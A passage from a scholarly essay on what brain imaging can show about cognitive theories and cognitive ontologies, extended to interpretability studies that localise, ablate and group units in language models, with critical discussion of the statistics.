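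Roskies's argument shows that imaging data can be relevant to psychological theories, but not how much difference the data should make. That depends on how often different regions perform the same function, and she accepts that some do. She thinks that evolution and the brain's architecture make different regions more likely to differ in function than to share one, and suggests using data from imaging and brain damage to estimate the probability that they share one.

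#### Results that merely fit a theory

A related objection, associated with Mole and Klein's *Confirmation, refutation and the evidence of fMRI* (2010), is that data can be consistent with a theory without supporting it. Coltheart made the same point in *How Can Functional Neuroimaging Inform Cognitive Theories?* (2013), calling the mistake of treating consistency as support the "consistency fallacy". He argued that imaging data support a theory only if the experiment could have had other outcomes that would have contradicted it. Page (2006), in *What can't functional neuroimaging tell the cognitive psychologist?*, had already argued that cognitive theories often make no necessary predictions about imaging data, so using the data to choose between them is inappropriate.

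Chatham (2013), in *The consistency fallacy and failures of theory embellishment*, replied that a theory can gain or lose support from data about which it is neutral, as long as its rival is not neutral. Suppose verbal and visual tasks have a 50% chance of activating different regions if they use separate working-memory systems, and a 20% chance if they share a single system. Finding different regions would favour separate systems by a factor of 2.5, while finding the same regions would favour a single system by a factor of 1.6 (80% against 50%).

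Chatham's reasoning is correct, but a theory that doesn't mention brain regions doesn't assign each outcome an equal chance. Someone has to supply the 50% and the 20%, and a critic can dispute both. Chatham accepts that the data can't help researchers choose between theories that all assign the same probabilities to the outcomes, and suggests that researchers in this position have often failed to develop their theories far enough.

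### How much should one experiment decide?

Henson's main reply to Coltheart was that single experiments rarely decide between psychological theories, whatever kind of data they use, and that theories gain or lose support gradually. He illustrated this with two disputes in which Coltheart thought behavioural data had distinguished between the theories. One was about reading aloud. English words with irregular spellings, such as "yacht", can't be sounded out by the usual rules. Coltheart argued that people can read these words aloud without accessing their meanings, and cited four patients who had lost much of their knowledge of meanings but still read such words normally.

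Henson cited a study of 48 patients with semantic dementia, which gradually destroys knowledge of meanings. Patients who had lost more of this knowledge had more trouble reading irregular words. Three patients read these words normally at first but got worse as the disease progressed. Henson took this as support for the theory that Coltheart had rejected. If disagreement about interpretation disqualifies imaging evidence, it disqualifies this evidence from patients too. This is a reason to hold both kinds of evidence to the same standard, but it isn't an example of an imaging study that decided between theories.

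Del Pinal and Nathan concede that imaging seldom confirms or refines a particular psychological hypothesis. Their examples instead use imaging to choose between rival explanations, as in Knutson's experiment on why people overvalue goods they own. This is a good answer to the claim that imaging is irrelevant, because both explanations are psychological and each is linked to different brain regions. But the argument depends on how selective those regions are, whereas Henson's method doesn't.

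Their later proposal to distinguish tasks by decoding patterns of activity avoids depending on particular regions but doesn't automatically meet Henson's criteria. A classifier could distinguish "remember" from "know" because one region is more active for "remember", a difference that a single-process theory also predicts.

*On the Relationship Between fMRI and Theories of Cognition* (2013) points out that imaging is most useful when researchers design a study around a prediction, and that many studies of which regions do what aren't designed this way. Mather, Cacioppo and Kanwisher (2013) write in *How fMRI Can Inform Cognitive Theories* that one question imaging can address is whether two tasks use common or distinct mechanisms. Researchers can ask the same question about a language model.

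### Do language models use the same units for beliefs and for hints?

When a woman looks at a flooded kitchen and says "Well, that went perfectly", listeners understand that she means the opposite. Pragmatic reasoning is working out what a speaker means beyond the literal words. It seems to require theory of mind, and studies of people have found that the two use overlapping brain regions.

In *On Emergent Social World Models*, Tsvilodub, Klumpp and colleagues (2026) asked whether this is also true of language models. Their functional integration hypothesis is that the two abilities share mechanisms "at least in substantial part", while the rival functional specialization hypothesis is that they use different ones.

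The team first compared scores across 48 models. Average accuracy on theory-of-mind tests correlated at 0.68 with average accuracy on pragmatic tests. Theory-of-mind scores also predicted pragmatic scores better than two tests of general language ability did. This fits integration, but stronger models tend to do better on most tasks, and two language tests can't control for every other ability.

#### The localizers and the ablations

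Tsvilodub and colleagues used localizers to look inside the models. AlKhamissi and colleagues had done this with ten belief stories and ten controls, but Tsvilodub and colleagues had GPT-5 write 100 new items for each condition, 1,400 in all, based on material from brain-imaging studies. In one story, Tom leaves his keys in a bowl, and Mia moves them to a drawer while he is out. The model has to complete a sentence about where Tom will look first. A control item asks about an outdated printed bus timetable. Like Tom's belief, the timetable is wrong, but the item doesn't involve anyone's beliefs.

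In another set, the belief and control items share the same story. Nora means to offer Ben half of 20 euros, but a glitch changes her offer to 1 euro and Ben rejects it. The belief question asks what Ben thinks Nora was doing, and the control question asks how much money he now has. The story's wording therefore can't explain differences in activity, though the wording of the questions still could.

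The procedure had four steps:

1. Record every unit in each layer's output at the last token before the answer.
2. Use a $t$-test to find units that respond differently to belief and control items, and keep at most the top 1%.
3. Set these units to zero and retest the model. Separately, do the same with an equal number of units that respond least to the contrast.
4. Compare the effects on theory of mind, pragmatics and general language ability.

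The team did this in 20 models with eight localizers, built from different combinations of the four sets of stories and two statistical methods. The next table gives the results averaged over all of them. A positive estimate for a drop means accuracy was lower after the ablation, and the team counted an effect as credible if its 95% interval excluded zero.

| Quantity | Estimate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
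| Drop in theory of mind | 0.25 | 0.14 to 0.35 |
| Extra drop compared with control units | 0.06 | 0.02 to 0.11 |
| Drop in pragmatics | 0.30 | 0.20 to 0.39 |
| Extra drop compared with control units | 0.07 | 0.02 to 0.12 |
| Drop in general language ability | 0.13 | −0.10 to 0.35 |
| Extra drop in pragmatics compared with language | 0.17 | −0.07 to 0.41 |

Integration predicted positive effects in every row except the fifth, where it predicted no drop. The first four predictions succeeded. The team also counts the fifth as a success, but the interval for that row includes a drop larger than the one estimated for theory of mind. The last prediction failed because the data don't establish that the ablation hurts pragmatics more than general language ability.

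Removing the selected units does only slightly more damage than removing the control units. Assuming the regression uses log-odds, as regressions of this kind normally do, a model that scored 60% on theory of mind would fall to about 54% without the selected units and about 55% without the control units. Removing the control units, which barely respond to the contrast, therefore does roughly three quarters as much damage.

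#### What the result supports

Tsvilodub and colleagues call their evidence for integration "suggestive", which seems right. If theory of mind and pragmatics were completely separate, removing units for theory of mind shouldn't have done extra harm to pragmatics, so the result is evidence against complete separation. But several accounts predict that harm, as the next table shows. "Yes" means more harm from removing the selected units than from removing control units.

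| Account | Theory of mind | Pragmatics | Entity tracking | General language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate mechanisms | Yes | No | No | No |
| Shared reasoning about minds | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Shared tracking of objects and people | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Shared general ability | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Observed | Yes | Yes | Probably | Unclear |

Entity tracking means keeping track of where things are and how they change as a text goes on. In selected models, the team found that removing units identified using the belief stories or the game stories affected entity tracking about as much as it affected theory of mind and pragmatics. They suggest that theory of mind and pragmatics may both rely on entity tracking. This would fit the example of Tom's keys, where a model has to know where the keys were and where they are now. Like the checking process in Henson's example, this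 explanation accounts for the result without a mechanism dedicated to the process in question.

Only the localizers based on the belief stories and the game stories produced the extra harm to both abilities, and for one version of the belief localizer the effect was marginal. The communication localizer did not produce it, even though it covers irony and deceit and so is closest to pragmatics. The team finds this puzzling. The cause may be the format, since the model had to classify a remark as literal, ironic, deceitful or meaningless in that localizer, but complete a sentence in the others.

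Showing that removing a group of units harms two abilities also doesn't show that individual units serve both. If a localizer selects 1,300 units, half could serve theory of mind and the other half pragmatics, and removing all of them would harm both. To rule this out, researchers could split the group, measure how removing each part affects both abilities, and check whether the parts that matter most for one also matter most for the other. They could also select units using pragmatic tasks and test whether removing those harms theory of mind.

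### What complete access changes

Tsvilodub and colleagues recorded the units directly, so they didn't have to worry, as Henson did, that blood flow might respond differently in different regions. They can also remove any units they choose, so they could test the entity-tracking explanation. They could find the units that matter for tracking objects in stories without people, then remove only the other units in the theory-of-mind group. If this still impaired pragmatic reasoning more than removing control units did, entity tracking would be a less likely explanation.

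Using recordings to choose between theories still requires a linking assumption about how internal activity relates to cognitive processes. A model might use different units for the same operation when the wording changes, or the same units for two unrelated operations. Different mechanisms can also fit the same recordings. Interventions can test some of these possibilities, but only after someone has worked out what results to expect under each.

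The theories also have to be specific enough to be proved wrong. The phrase "in substantial part" leaves open how much sharing integration requires, and Tsvilodub and colleagues accept that sharing is probably a matter of degree. Suppose that removing theory-of-mind units lowers theory-of-mind scores by 10 points more than removing control units does. An extra drop of 9 points in pragmatic scores would favour integration, and an extra drop of 1 point would favour specialization. If the extra drop were 5 points, supporters of either hypothesis could claim the result, unless they had committed beforehand to how large a drop would count against them.

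## Revising the list of cognitive processes from brain data

A brain region can look unselective because psychologists have the wrong list of cognitive processes. Poldrack raised this possibility about his own estimate for Broca's area. BrainMap's labels are coarse, and a region weakly tied to "language" might be closely tied to a narrower process, or to one that is shared by language and other abilities.

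Suppose the region's function is to put things in order. It is active in 60% of tasks that require ordering and 5% of tasks that don't, which gives a likelihood ratio of 12. Suppose also that 25% of language tasks require ordering, compared with 6% of other tasks. The region will then be active in 18.8% of language tasks and 8.3% of other tasks, a ratio of 2.3, which is the same as Poldrack found. Someone whose database distinguishes only between language and non-language tasks would conclude that the region's activity is weak evidence of what people are doing.

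A cognitive ontology is a list of the kinds of cognitive process and the relations between them. The neuroscientist György Buzsáki traces much of the usual list's vocabulary to William James, who wrote in 1890 about attention, memory, imagination and reasoning. Since the early 2000s, some researchers have tried to use brain data to correct the list.

### One label for everything a region does

In 2005 Cathy Price and Karl Friston proposed defining cognitive functions by starting from brain regions. For example, they looked for a single function that would explain all the activity of the posterior lateral fusiform, an area on the underside of the brain that is active in many tasks, including reading. They suggested sensorimotor integration, which means linking what someone perceives to what they do. On this view, the region seems to have many functions only because the existing labels are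 too specific. With suitably abstract labels, activity and function would each predict the other.

Describing a region's function more abstractly makes the inference safer but the conclusion less informative. If 90% of the tasks that people do in scanners involve sensorimotor integration, then becoming certain that a task involves it raises the probability only from 0.9 to 1, and doesn't help to tell reading from naming a picture. Klein, in *Cognitive ontology and region- versus network-oriented analyses*, argues that such abstract descriptions are unlikely to be cognitively interesting. It is also easy to find a vague phrase that covers any set of tasks after seeing which ones activate a region. A better test of the label would be to use it to predict which new tasks will activate the region.

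### Keeping tasks apart from processes

Neuroscientists often name a task after the process it supposedly measures. *The cognitive paradigm ontology* (2012) points out that tasks that share a name, such as "working memory task", can differ greatly in what people see, what they are told to do and how they respond. It therefore describes experiments by these observable features, building on BrainMap's taxonomy.

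The Cognitive Atlas, an online resource from Poldrack's laboratory, lists processes and tasks separately and records which tasks measure which processes. According to the overview *Cognitive Atlas*, this allows researchers to pool scans from laboratories that studied the same process with different tasks. The separation also makes disagreements easier to state. In the Stroop task, for example, people name the ink colour of a printed word, which may itself name another colour. Nobody disputes that description, but a researcher can still reject the theoretical claim that the task measures response inhibition.

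Cognitive control is the ability to direct one's own thoughts and actions towards a goal. Each task that the literature associated with cognitive control was also associated with at least one other process, such as working memory or response inhibition, and these associations changed over the years. The philosopher Carrie Figdor (2011) argues that a term keeps the same meaning across studies only if researchers keep using the same tasks to study the process it names, so a useful list of processes depends on a useful list of tasks.

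### Can brain activity separate the control processes?

One influential theory divides cognitive control into three functions: switching between tasks, updating the contents of working memory, and inhibiting responses. Cooper (2010), in *Cognitive Control*, asks whether functions like these are separate components of the mind or emerge from how other components work together.

In the same year, Agatha Lenartowicz and colleagues used published imaging results to test distinctions of this kind. They reasoned that if two terms name different processes, a classifier trained on the activity reported in studies of each should be able to tell which process a new study examined. Their classifiers could distinguish several of the processes, including working memory and response inhibition, but had trouble with task switching.

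This doesn't rule out task switching, which might consist of selecting one response while inhibiting another. Its activity would then resemble the activity for both, and it would belong on the list as a compound. *Defining an Ontology of Cognitive Control Requires Attention to Component Interactions* (2011) argues that control processes interact in complicated ways, so differences between task descriptions may not correspond directly to differences between components. It recommends identifying the components and their interactions together.

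The successes are also open to interpretation because, as Weiskopf points out, the studies may differ in incidental ways. If most working memory studies used letters and most inhibition studies used arrows, a classifier could tell them apart by the stimuli rather than by the cognitive processes. Figdor thinks that combining imaging data with text mining can suggest hypotheses for developing an ontology, which seems about right.

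### Components that many tasks share

Lenartowicz's approach tests categories that psychologists already have. Yeo, Krienen and colleagues (2014), in *Functional Specialization and Flexibility in Human Association Cortex*, instead estimated new ones. They assumed that each task engages several cognitive components, and that each component involves several brain regions, which may overlap. Their model can be written as

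$$P(v \mid t) = \sum_c P(v \mid c)\,P(c \mid t)$$

Here $P(v \mid t)$ is the probability that an activation reported for task $t$ lies at voxel $v$. It depends on how much the task uses each component $c$ and on how often that component produces activity at $v$.

The team applied this model, with 12 components, to more than 10,000 BrainMap experiments covering 83 kinds of task. The algorithm estimates both sets of probabilities on the right of the equation from the coordinates and task labels. It starts with guesses, calculates how likely each component is to have produced each activation, uses the results to improve the guesses, and repeats.

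Researchers can use the result for reverse inference about components. Suppose component 1 produces 10% of its activations in a certain area, and component 2 produces 2% of its activations there. If 70% of a task's activations come from component 1 and 30% from component 2, an activation in that area has a 92% chance of coming from component 1. If the shares are 20% and 80%, the chance falls to 56%.

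Some regions were specialised for one component, while others contributed to several. Yeo and colleagues then examined scans of 1,000 resting people and found that activity in regions specialised for the same component tended to rise and fall together. This is good evidence that the components correspond to real networks, because people at rest aren't doing any of BrainMap's tasks.

It is weaker evidence that the components are cognitive processes. A researcher still has to decide what each component does by looking at the tasks that use it most, much as someone names a feature in a language model from the passages that activate it. McCaffrey and Machery warn against treating the mathematical products of such an analysis as psychological entities, which they call reification. An algorithm set to return 12 components will do so even if the mind does not have 12 corresponding processes.

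### Domains derived from 18,155 papers

*A data-driven framework for mapping domains of human neurobiology* (Beam, Potts and colleagues, 2021) compared categories derived from brain data with those in two systems written by experts. One is the Research Domain Criteria (RDoC), a framework from the US National Institute of Mental Health that describes mental illness in terms of basic functions such as responses to threat or reward. The other is the *Diagnostic and Statistical Manual* (DSM), which psychiatrists use to diagnose disorders from symptoms.

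The team collected 18,155 imaging papers containing 605,292 coordinates, and assigned the coordinates to 118 brain structures. They also compiled 1,683 terms for mental functions and tasks, then built the categories as follows:

1. In 12,708 of the papers, count how often each term appears together with activity in each structure.
2. Convert each count into pointwise mutual information, which measures how far it exceeds what chance would produce.
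3. Sort the structures into $k$ groups, called circuits, so that structures with similar terms end up together.
4. Give each circuit the 25 terms that correlate best with its structures. Then shorten the list, to as few as five terms, by checking on another 3,631 papers how well terms and structures predict each other.
5. Name each domain, meaning a circuit with its terms, after the term that is most connected to the others.

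The measure in the second step, for a term $T$ and activity $A$, is

$$\mathrm{PMI}(T, A) = \log \frac{P(T, A)}{P(T)\,P(A)}$$

If a term appears in 1% of papers and a structure in 10%, they would appear together in 0.1% by chance. If they appear together in 0.4%, the fraction is 4, close to the likelihood ratio of 4.1. However, rare terms can score very highly. For the left amygdala, none of the 25 highest-scoring terms appeared in more than 0.2% of papers. The team therefore switched to correlations in the fourth step. These correlations gave "fear", "emotion" and "memory" as the terms most strongly associated with the amygdala's circuit.

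Beam and colleagues tried every number of domains $k$ from 2 to 50. They chose six for the main comparison, partly because six domains are easy to interpret, but they stress that no number is best for every purpose. The six domains were memory, reward, cognition, vision, language and manipulation. With eight, the memory domain split into one for memory, centred on the hippocampus, and one for emotion, centred on the amygdala. With 22, there were separate domains for encoding and recalling memories.

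#### How the domains compared

The next table gives the six domains' advantage over each expert framework on papers the team hadn't used to build them. For the last two rows, these papers include the ones used to shorten the lists of terms. The ranges are 99.9% confidence intervals.

| Test | Advantage over RDoC | Advantage over DSM |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting a domain's terms from coordinates (AUROC) | 0.019 to 0.073 | 0.032 to 0.111 |
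| Papers in different domains differ more than papers in the same one | 0.031 to 0.044 | None reported |
| Papers resemble the typical pattern for their domain | None reported | 0.051 to 0.179 |

The data-driven domains therefore did better than each framework on two of the three tests. RDoC's designers wanted categories closer to the brain than psychiatric diagnoses are, but the DSM's categories divided the papers more cleanly than RDoC's did (second row).

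Prediction improved modestly. If RDoC's average AUROC were 0.65, adding 0.046, the middle of the interval, would raise the likelihood ratio of a typical prediction from about 1.5 to 1.8, assuming normally distributed scores with equal variance. When the team repeated the work with neural networks, the advantage over RDoC was still significant at the 99% level but no longer at the 99.9% level.

The comparison also favours the data-driven domains. Beam and colleagues chose the length of each data-driven domain's list of terms by how well the terms and brain structures predicted each other, then tested how well the structures predicted the terms. They chose RDoC's terms by similarity of meaning to the framework's own vocabulary. Some of the data-driven domains' advantage could therefore come from picking words that are easy to predict. Testing on new papers guards against overfitting but doesn't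 remove this difference. A fairer test would shorten RDoC's lists by the same rule. The classifiers used all 118 structures for every domain, so this test compares the lists of terms and not the circuits.

#### What the domains merge

Some of the domains combine processes that psychologists usually separate. Manipulation includes both perceiving a stimulus and responding to it, long treated as separate stages. The cognition domain mixes cognitive control with salience and emotion. With six domains, pleasant and unpleasant emotions share a circuit within the memory domain, whereas RDoC puts them in separate domains.

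Beam and colleagues note that some of these mergers may be due to the limits of fMRI. Recordings from neurons in the rodent amygdala distinguish positive from negative emotional value, which fMRI may be too coarse to detect. If two processes use intermingled neurons, an analysis of coordinates will tend to merge them, but that isn't a reason for psychologists to merge them too. The method also assigns each structure to exactly one circuit, even if no single domain describes it well, as may be the case for the insula and anterior cingulate, which are active in a wide range of tasks.

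### Are the old categories built in?

Burnston (2022), in *Cognitive Ontologies, Task Ontologies, and Explanation in Cognitive Neuroscience*, describes the hope that databases and machine learning will reveal the large-scale functional organisation of the brain. The data come from experiments that psychologists designed around their existing categories, so a new list of cognitive processes derived from them may reproduce the old one. For example, a researcher studying working memory picks a task that is supposed to require it, then writes a paper about working memory. *Towards an ontology of cognitive processes and their neural substrates* notes that an ordinary meta-analysis assumes that the tasks measure the process they are said to measure.

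Yeo's model is less likely than Beam's to reproduce existing categories of cognitive process, because it receives labels for tasks rather than processes. Beam's 1,683 terms came from sources that include RDoC, BrainMap and the Cognitive Atlas, and the model can regroup those terms but can't add new ones. Beam and colleagues accept that the literature contains confirmation bias and reification, but reply that defining functions and circuits together reduces their effect.

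To test this, they derived six domains from the terms alone and added the brain structures afterwards. Domains for emotion and inference appeared, while those for reward and manipulation disappeared. The new domains resembled both expert frameworks more than the original six did. This is evidence that the brain coordinates influenced the original domains, which therefore didn't just reflect how psychologists write.

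The terms-only control is less decisive than it looks, because the team also changed how they chose the terms and circuits. For this version, they picked the number of terms by similarity of meaning, then kept the structures that co-occurred with those terms more often than chance. They had used the same procedure for RDoC and the DSM, which could make the results more alike for reasons unrelated to the coordinates. The control also can't show that the changes were improvements.

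Even with perfect labels, an analysis cannot separate two processes that always occur together in the tasks studied. Suppose every task that requires people to hold a phone number in mind also requires them to ignore distractions. Any analysis of these tasks will treat the two processes as one. Only a new task that requires one without the other could separate them, and someone has to suspect the difference before designing it. *How to build a cognitive ontology* discusses the related problem that researchers sometimes use one task to measure two capacities.

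Researchers can at least avoid depending on the words in papers. *A data-driven latent variable approach to validating the research domain criteria* (Quah, Jo and colleagues, 2025) tested RDoC on 84 whole-brain activation maps from 19 studies with 6,192 participants. These maps preserve the activity at every location, whereas Beam's data contained only reported peaks. The team developed their models on 37 maps chosen to represent the RDoC domains evenly and held back the other 47.

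They used bifactor analysis, which treats each map as a mixture of a general pattern and a pattern specific to one domain:

$$\text{map}_i = a_i\,G + b_i\,S_{d(i)} + \text{error}$$

Here $G$ is the pattern common to all tasks, $S_{d(i)}$ is the pattern for the domain to which map $i$ belongs, and $a_i$ and $b_i$ are the amounts of each in that map. Without $G$, two maps could seem to belong to the same domain just because both include the regions that almost every task activates. A model that included $G$ and split up RDoC's cognitive domain fitted the maps better than RDoC did.

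That result agrees with Beam's conclusion that RDoC needs revising, and it comes from a different kind of data. But the maps still came from tasks that psychologists designed, and a general pattern could reflect what all scanner tasks have in common, such as looking at a screen and pressing a button. In *Refining RDoC Using Individual-Level Task fMRI Factor Models*, Quah, Pirzada and colleagues extended the approach from group averages to individuals' scans in the Human Connectome Project. They report reproducible patterns across the brain. That project used only seven tasks, which limits how many processes anyone could separate with its data.

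### Do the categories have to fit the brain?

All of these studies treat a poor match between a category and the brain as a reason to change the category. Some philosophers disagree. Psychologists introduced "memory" to explain what people can do, such as recognising a face after ten years, and the category may explain this well even if no region or circuit corresponds to it. Beam and colleagues concede that the circuitry for one mental function may differ between people, and within one person over time. These philosophers would drop a category only if it fails in psychology, for instance if the tasks meant to measure it give unrelated scores.

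That is a reasonable defence of the categories, but it doesn't make them easier to infer from a scan. If memory has no consistent pattern of activity, its likelihood ratio will be low everywhere in the brain, and psychologists who keep the category will have to study it mainly through behaviour.

Anderson offers a different explanation for why regions seem unselective. According to his theory of neural reuse, evolution and learning put existing regions to new uses instead of building a new region for every ability. For example, a region that helps control the fingers might also help with counting. If he is right, abilities differ mainly in which regions they combine, so it is a mistake to look for the one process that each region performs. Anderson still wants to revise the list of processes, using each region's profile of activity across many tasks.

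Klein and the contextualists keep the specific descriptions that Price and Friston wanted to replace, but make them relative to context. A region can do different things in different contexts, depending on the network it is working with. Price and Friston accepted that a structure's function depends on the areas with which it interacts, although they thought that its fixed connections limit the range of functions it can have. Yeo's findings fit this picture, since a flexible region's connections to specialised regions predicted which components it took part in.

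Under Price and Friston's proposal, someone could infer sensorimotor integration whenever the fusiform area is active. A contextualist would infer reading if language areas were active too, and something else if they weren't. The contextualist's conclusion is more informative, but it requires a separate likelihood ratio for each context, each estimated from fewer studies. It also requires a limit on what counts as a context, because almost any region will look selective in a narrow enough one.

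## Deriving cognitive functions from language-model activity

Researchers can also try to derive a list of cognitive functions from a language model, which can do far more tasks than any volunteer in a scanner. Some start from human categories, such as language or social reasoning, and look for the units involved in each. This approach can show that a category has no dedicated units, but it can't suggest a category to replace it. Others group the units by how they respond and name the groups afterwards, which could produce categories that no psychologist has thought of.

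### How NeuroCogMap works

Sun, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *NeuroCogMap Reveals Cognitive Organization of Large Language Models*, group first and name afterwards. They borrow the word "parcel" from neuroscience, where it means a region on a map of the cortex. Their parcels are groups of sparse autoencoder features, which can come from different layers. They built their main map, for Gemma 2 2B, as follows:

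1. **Choose the tasks.** Collect 5,683 conference papers on language models, merge the abilities they mention into 45 capabilities, such as causal reasoning and safety, and take the datasets that the papers used to test each one.
2. **Record the features.** Run each question and its target answer through the model, and average every feature's activation over each sentence of the answer. The autoencoders have 16,384 features in each of 26 layers.
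3. **Discard uninformative features.** Keep those that are active in more than 3% of sentences, then drop the half that respond most broadly.
4. **Group the rest.** Put features that respond to the same sentences in the same parcel, with a small penalty for combining distant layers.
5. **Name the parcels.** Show GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, the keywords, datasets and 50 of the examples that activate a parcel most. It writes a name, such as "Country Identification", and a description.
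6. **Link parcels to capabilities.** Score each pair by how active the parcel is on the capability's datasets, how much steering it changes the probability of the right answers, and how similar the two descriptions are.

To measure how broadly a feature responds, the team used

$$G = 1 - \frac{(\text{mean activation})^2}{\text{mean squared activation}}$$

$G$ is 0.95 for a feature that is equally active in 5% of sentences and silent in the rest, and 0.4 for one that is equally active in 60%. $G$ measures selectivity for a set of sentences, not for a cognitive process, so a feature that responds only to semicolons would score highly. The 3% rule also excludes features for anything as rare as deception, unless the datasets contain many examples of it.

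The team tried between 10 and 300 parcels and chose 270, which had the highest combined score. A language model's ratings of how good the descriptions were and how little they overlapped made up 60% of that score. Since 270 is close to the top of the range, a larger number might have scored higher.

### Testing the parcels

Texts that strongly activated the same parcel had an average similarity of 0.638, compared with 0.433 for texts that activated different parcels. The reported test statistic is the highest possible for 270 parcels, so the difference was in the same direction for every parcel. But texts on the same subject or in the same format also resemble each other, so a parcel could show this difference just because its features all respond to chemistry questions.

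In a harder test on 40 held-out datasets, GPT-OSS-20B used the parcel descriptions to predict which parcels each new example would activate. Its predictions matched the real activity better than predictions based on random clusters, individual neurons or keywords alone. The descriptions therefore apply beyond the texts used to produce them. But like the detection scores for single features, this result only measures how well activity can be predicted from text and leaves the reverse inference untested.

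Sun and colleagues built similar maps for two other models, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B, and matched parcels across models that had similar descriptions. Activity in matched parcels corresponded more closely than activity in random pairs. This is evidence that something recurs across models, though two parcels that respond to the same subject would also correspond. The team reports that matched parcels usually have similar functions too, but matching by description nearly guarantees this.

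They also steered each parcel on 100 factual questions and checked whether the answers became more similar to the parcel's description. For each question they kept the best result from several steering strengths, and they left out answers that didn't change. This makes success too easy, because if a random change is as likely to raise the similarity as to lower it, the best of four independent attempts will raise it 94% of the time.

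Two tests supported the links between parcels and capabilities. Parcels linked to a capability were more active on its datasets than unrelated parcels, and suppressing them lowered the probability of correct answers more than suppressing unrelated parcels did. The differences were moderate, at about 0.4 to 0.7 standard deviations. The suppression test is partly circular because the team had used the effects of steering to choose the links, and they reported using new examples only for the activity test. Suppression also subtracted each feature's direction at its maximum recorded strength, even on tokens where the feature was inactive, which can disrupt a model in ways that removing the feature's actual activity would not.

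Finally, the team sorted the capabilities into four levels: perception, representation, abstraction and application. To test whether higher levels depend on lower ones, they trained small models from scratch on invented biographies. Training the models to look up single facts improved their answers to questions that combine two facts, and it helped more than an equal amount of extra training on the combined questions. This is good evidence that one ability can build on another, but the experiment didn't involve parcels.

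### Using the map to detect failures

Sun and colleagues used parcels, capabilities and the correlations among them to detect hallucinations, which are false answers that a model presents as fact. Across six benchmarks, the average AUROC was 0.681 for Gemma 2 2B and 0.840 for Gemma 2 9B, better than the uncertainty measures and probes they tried. If scores for true and false answers follow bell curves with equal spread, a score above the midpoint between the two averages would be about 1.7 times as likely for a false answer as for a true one with the smaller model, and about 3.1 times as likely with the larger. For the smaller model, such a score is weak evidence that a given answer is false.

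The "Country Identification" parcel was more active during false answers on TruthfulQA, whose questions invite common misconceptions, but more active during true answers on NQ-Open, which has plain factual questions. The differences were about 39 and 40 units of activation. Sun and colleagues conclude that false answers to the misleading questions come from retrieving facts without checking them, while false answers to the plain ones come from failing to coordinate retrieval. But they recorded the activity while the model produced its answer, so the parcel may have been more active during false answers on TruthfulQA only because those answers name countries more often.

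The same problem affects their detector for failures to refuse harmful requests, which reached an AUROC of about 0.99 in both models. A refusal reads very differently from instructions for a crime, so someone could tell them apart from the text alone, without seeing any activations. Steering six parcels or fewer raised Gemma 2 2B's refusal rate on one set of harmful requests from 38.3% to 98.6%, which shows that the parcels can strongly affect refusals. But a model that refused everything would also score close to 100%, so the steered model should also be tested on harmless requests.

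### Communities of modules

In *Unraveling the cognitive patterns of Large Language Models through module communities*, Bhandari, Chen and Gao (2025) started with human skills, such as planning and working memory, from the psychological literature, which groups them into broader functions such as memory and social cognition. They then had ChatGPT 3.5 tag up to 100 questions from each of 174 datasets with the skills needed to answer them.

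Their units, called modules, were whole weight matrices, seven in each layer. For each dataset, they estimated how much each weight mattered and pruned the ones that mattered least. A module's importance was the share of its weights that survived, reduced if pruning changed the model's accuracy. If 80% of a module's weights survived and accuracy fell by 10 percentage points, its importance was 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72.

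They then linked skills to modules through the datasets:

$$\text{link}(\text{skill}, \text{module}) = \sum_{\text{datasets}} (\text{questions needing the skill}) \times (\text{importance of the module})$$

Two skills are closely connected if they have strong links to the same modules. An algorithm sorted the skills into communities of densely connected skills. The team compared these communities with the human categories using the adjusted Rand index, which is 1 for identical groupings and about 0 for a chance match. The index stayed between −0.05 and 0.08 in three models, whichever way the team pruned them. By contrast, Han and colleagues clustered tasks by their most important neurons, and the clusters matched four human domains with an index of 0.78.

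The difference in methods could explain much of this gap. Han's team studied individual neurons with tasks chosen to fit the four domains, whereas a weight matrix contains millions of weights and most questions need several skills. Summing over datasets further blurs the differences between skills. Suppose 60 of 100 questions in one dataset need planning and 40 need empathy, and the numbers are reversed in another dataset. If a module's importance is 0.9 for the first dataset and 0.7 for the second, its link to planning is 82 (0.9 × 60 + 0.7 × 40) and its link to empathy is 78 (0.9 × 40 + 0.7 × 60). The chance-level match is therefore weak evidence that models organise skills differently from people.

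Bhandari and colleagues also grouped the modules into communities and found that each had its own mix of skills. They then fine-tuned the models (trained them further) on the datasets associated with a community. Training only that community's modules changed the weights most but gave no clear gain in accuracy over training the same number of random modules. Training all the modules worked best. The team compares this with the brains of birds and small mammals, where specialised parts depend heavily on one another. A simpler explanation is that the communities don't identify the modules that matter. Fine-tuning also tests where a model can learn a skill, which may not be where it already performs that skill.

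### Networks without names

Liu, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Brain-Inspired Exploration of Functional Networks and Key Neurons in Large Language Models*, applied independent component analysis, a common method for finding networks in fMRI data, to language-model neurons. The method separates mixed signals into sources that are as independent as possible, such as the individual voices in a recording of a crowded room. The team treated each neuron's output over a text like a voxel's signal over time. Each component is a set of neurons that tend to be active together.

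Researchers extracted ten template networks from a large group of texts, including news, encyclopedia articles, mathematics and code. They then searched other texts, one at a time, for the same networks, and counted a match if the shared neurons made up more than 20% of all the distinct neurons in the two networks. Two networks of 30 neurons would match if they shared only 11.

Even by this lenient standard, the networks recurred much less often in the larger models. The reported counts add up to 2,716 matches for GPT-2, 648 for Qwen2.5 3B and 19 for ChatGLM3 6B. Liu and colleagues suggest that larger models divide their functions more finely, so ten components are too few. That is possible, but we would also expect these counts if the method found no stable networks in ChatGLM3.

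The team then silenced the networks. With all its neurons active, a version of GPT-2 trained to sort news stories was right 86.1% of the time. Its accuracy fell to 57.5% without the 36 neurons in one network, but only to 85.4% without the 37 in another. Silencing a random 15% of all neurons lowered it only to 84.9%.

It is less clear that the networks have separate functions. With all ten silenced, Qwen scored zero on a test of whether film reviews are positive or negative, where guessing would get about half right, so the model had stopped giving usable answers. The method also keeps the neurons that contribute most to each component, so a fairer control would silence random neurons with equally large outputs. Liu and colleagues don't assign the networks to cognitive functions, and their results provide no basis for choosing which functions to assign.

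### Where human categories enter

| Study | What the team grouped | Human input before grouping | Human input after grouping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sun and colleagues | Features that respond to the same sentences | Datasets made to test 45 capabilities | Names, links to the 45 capabilities, four levels |
| Bhandari and colleagues | Skills that share modules, and modules that share skills | Skill tags on every question | Comparison with psychological categories |
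| Liu and colleagues | Neurons that are active together | Four types of text | None |

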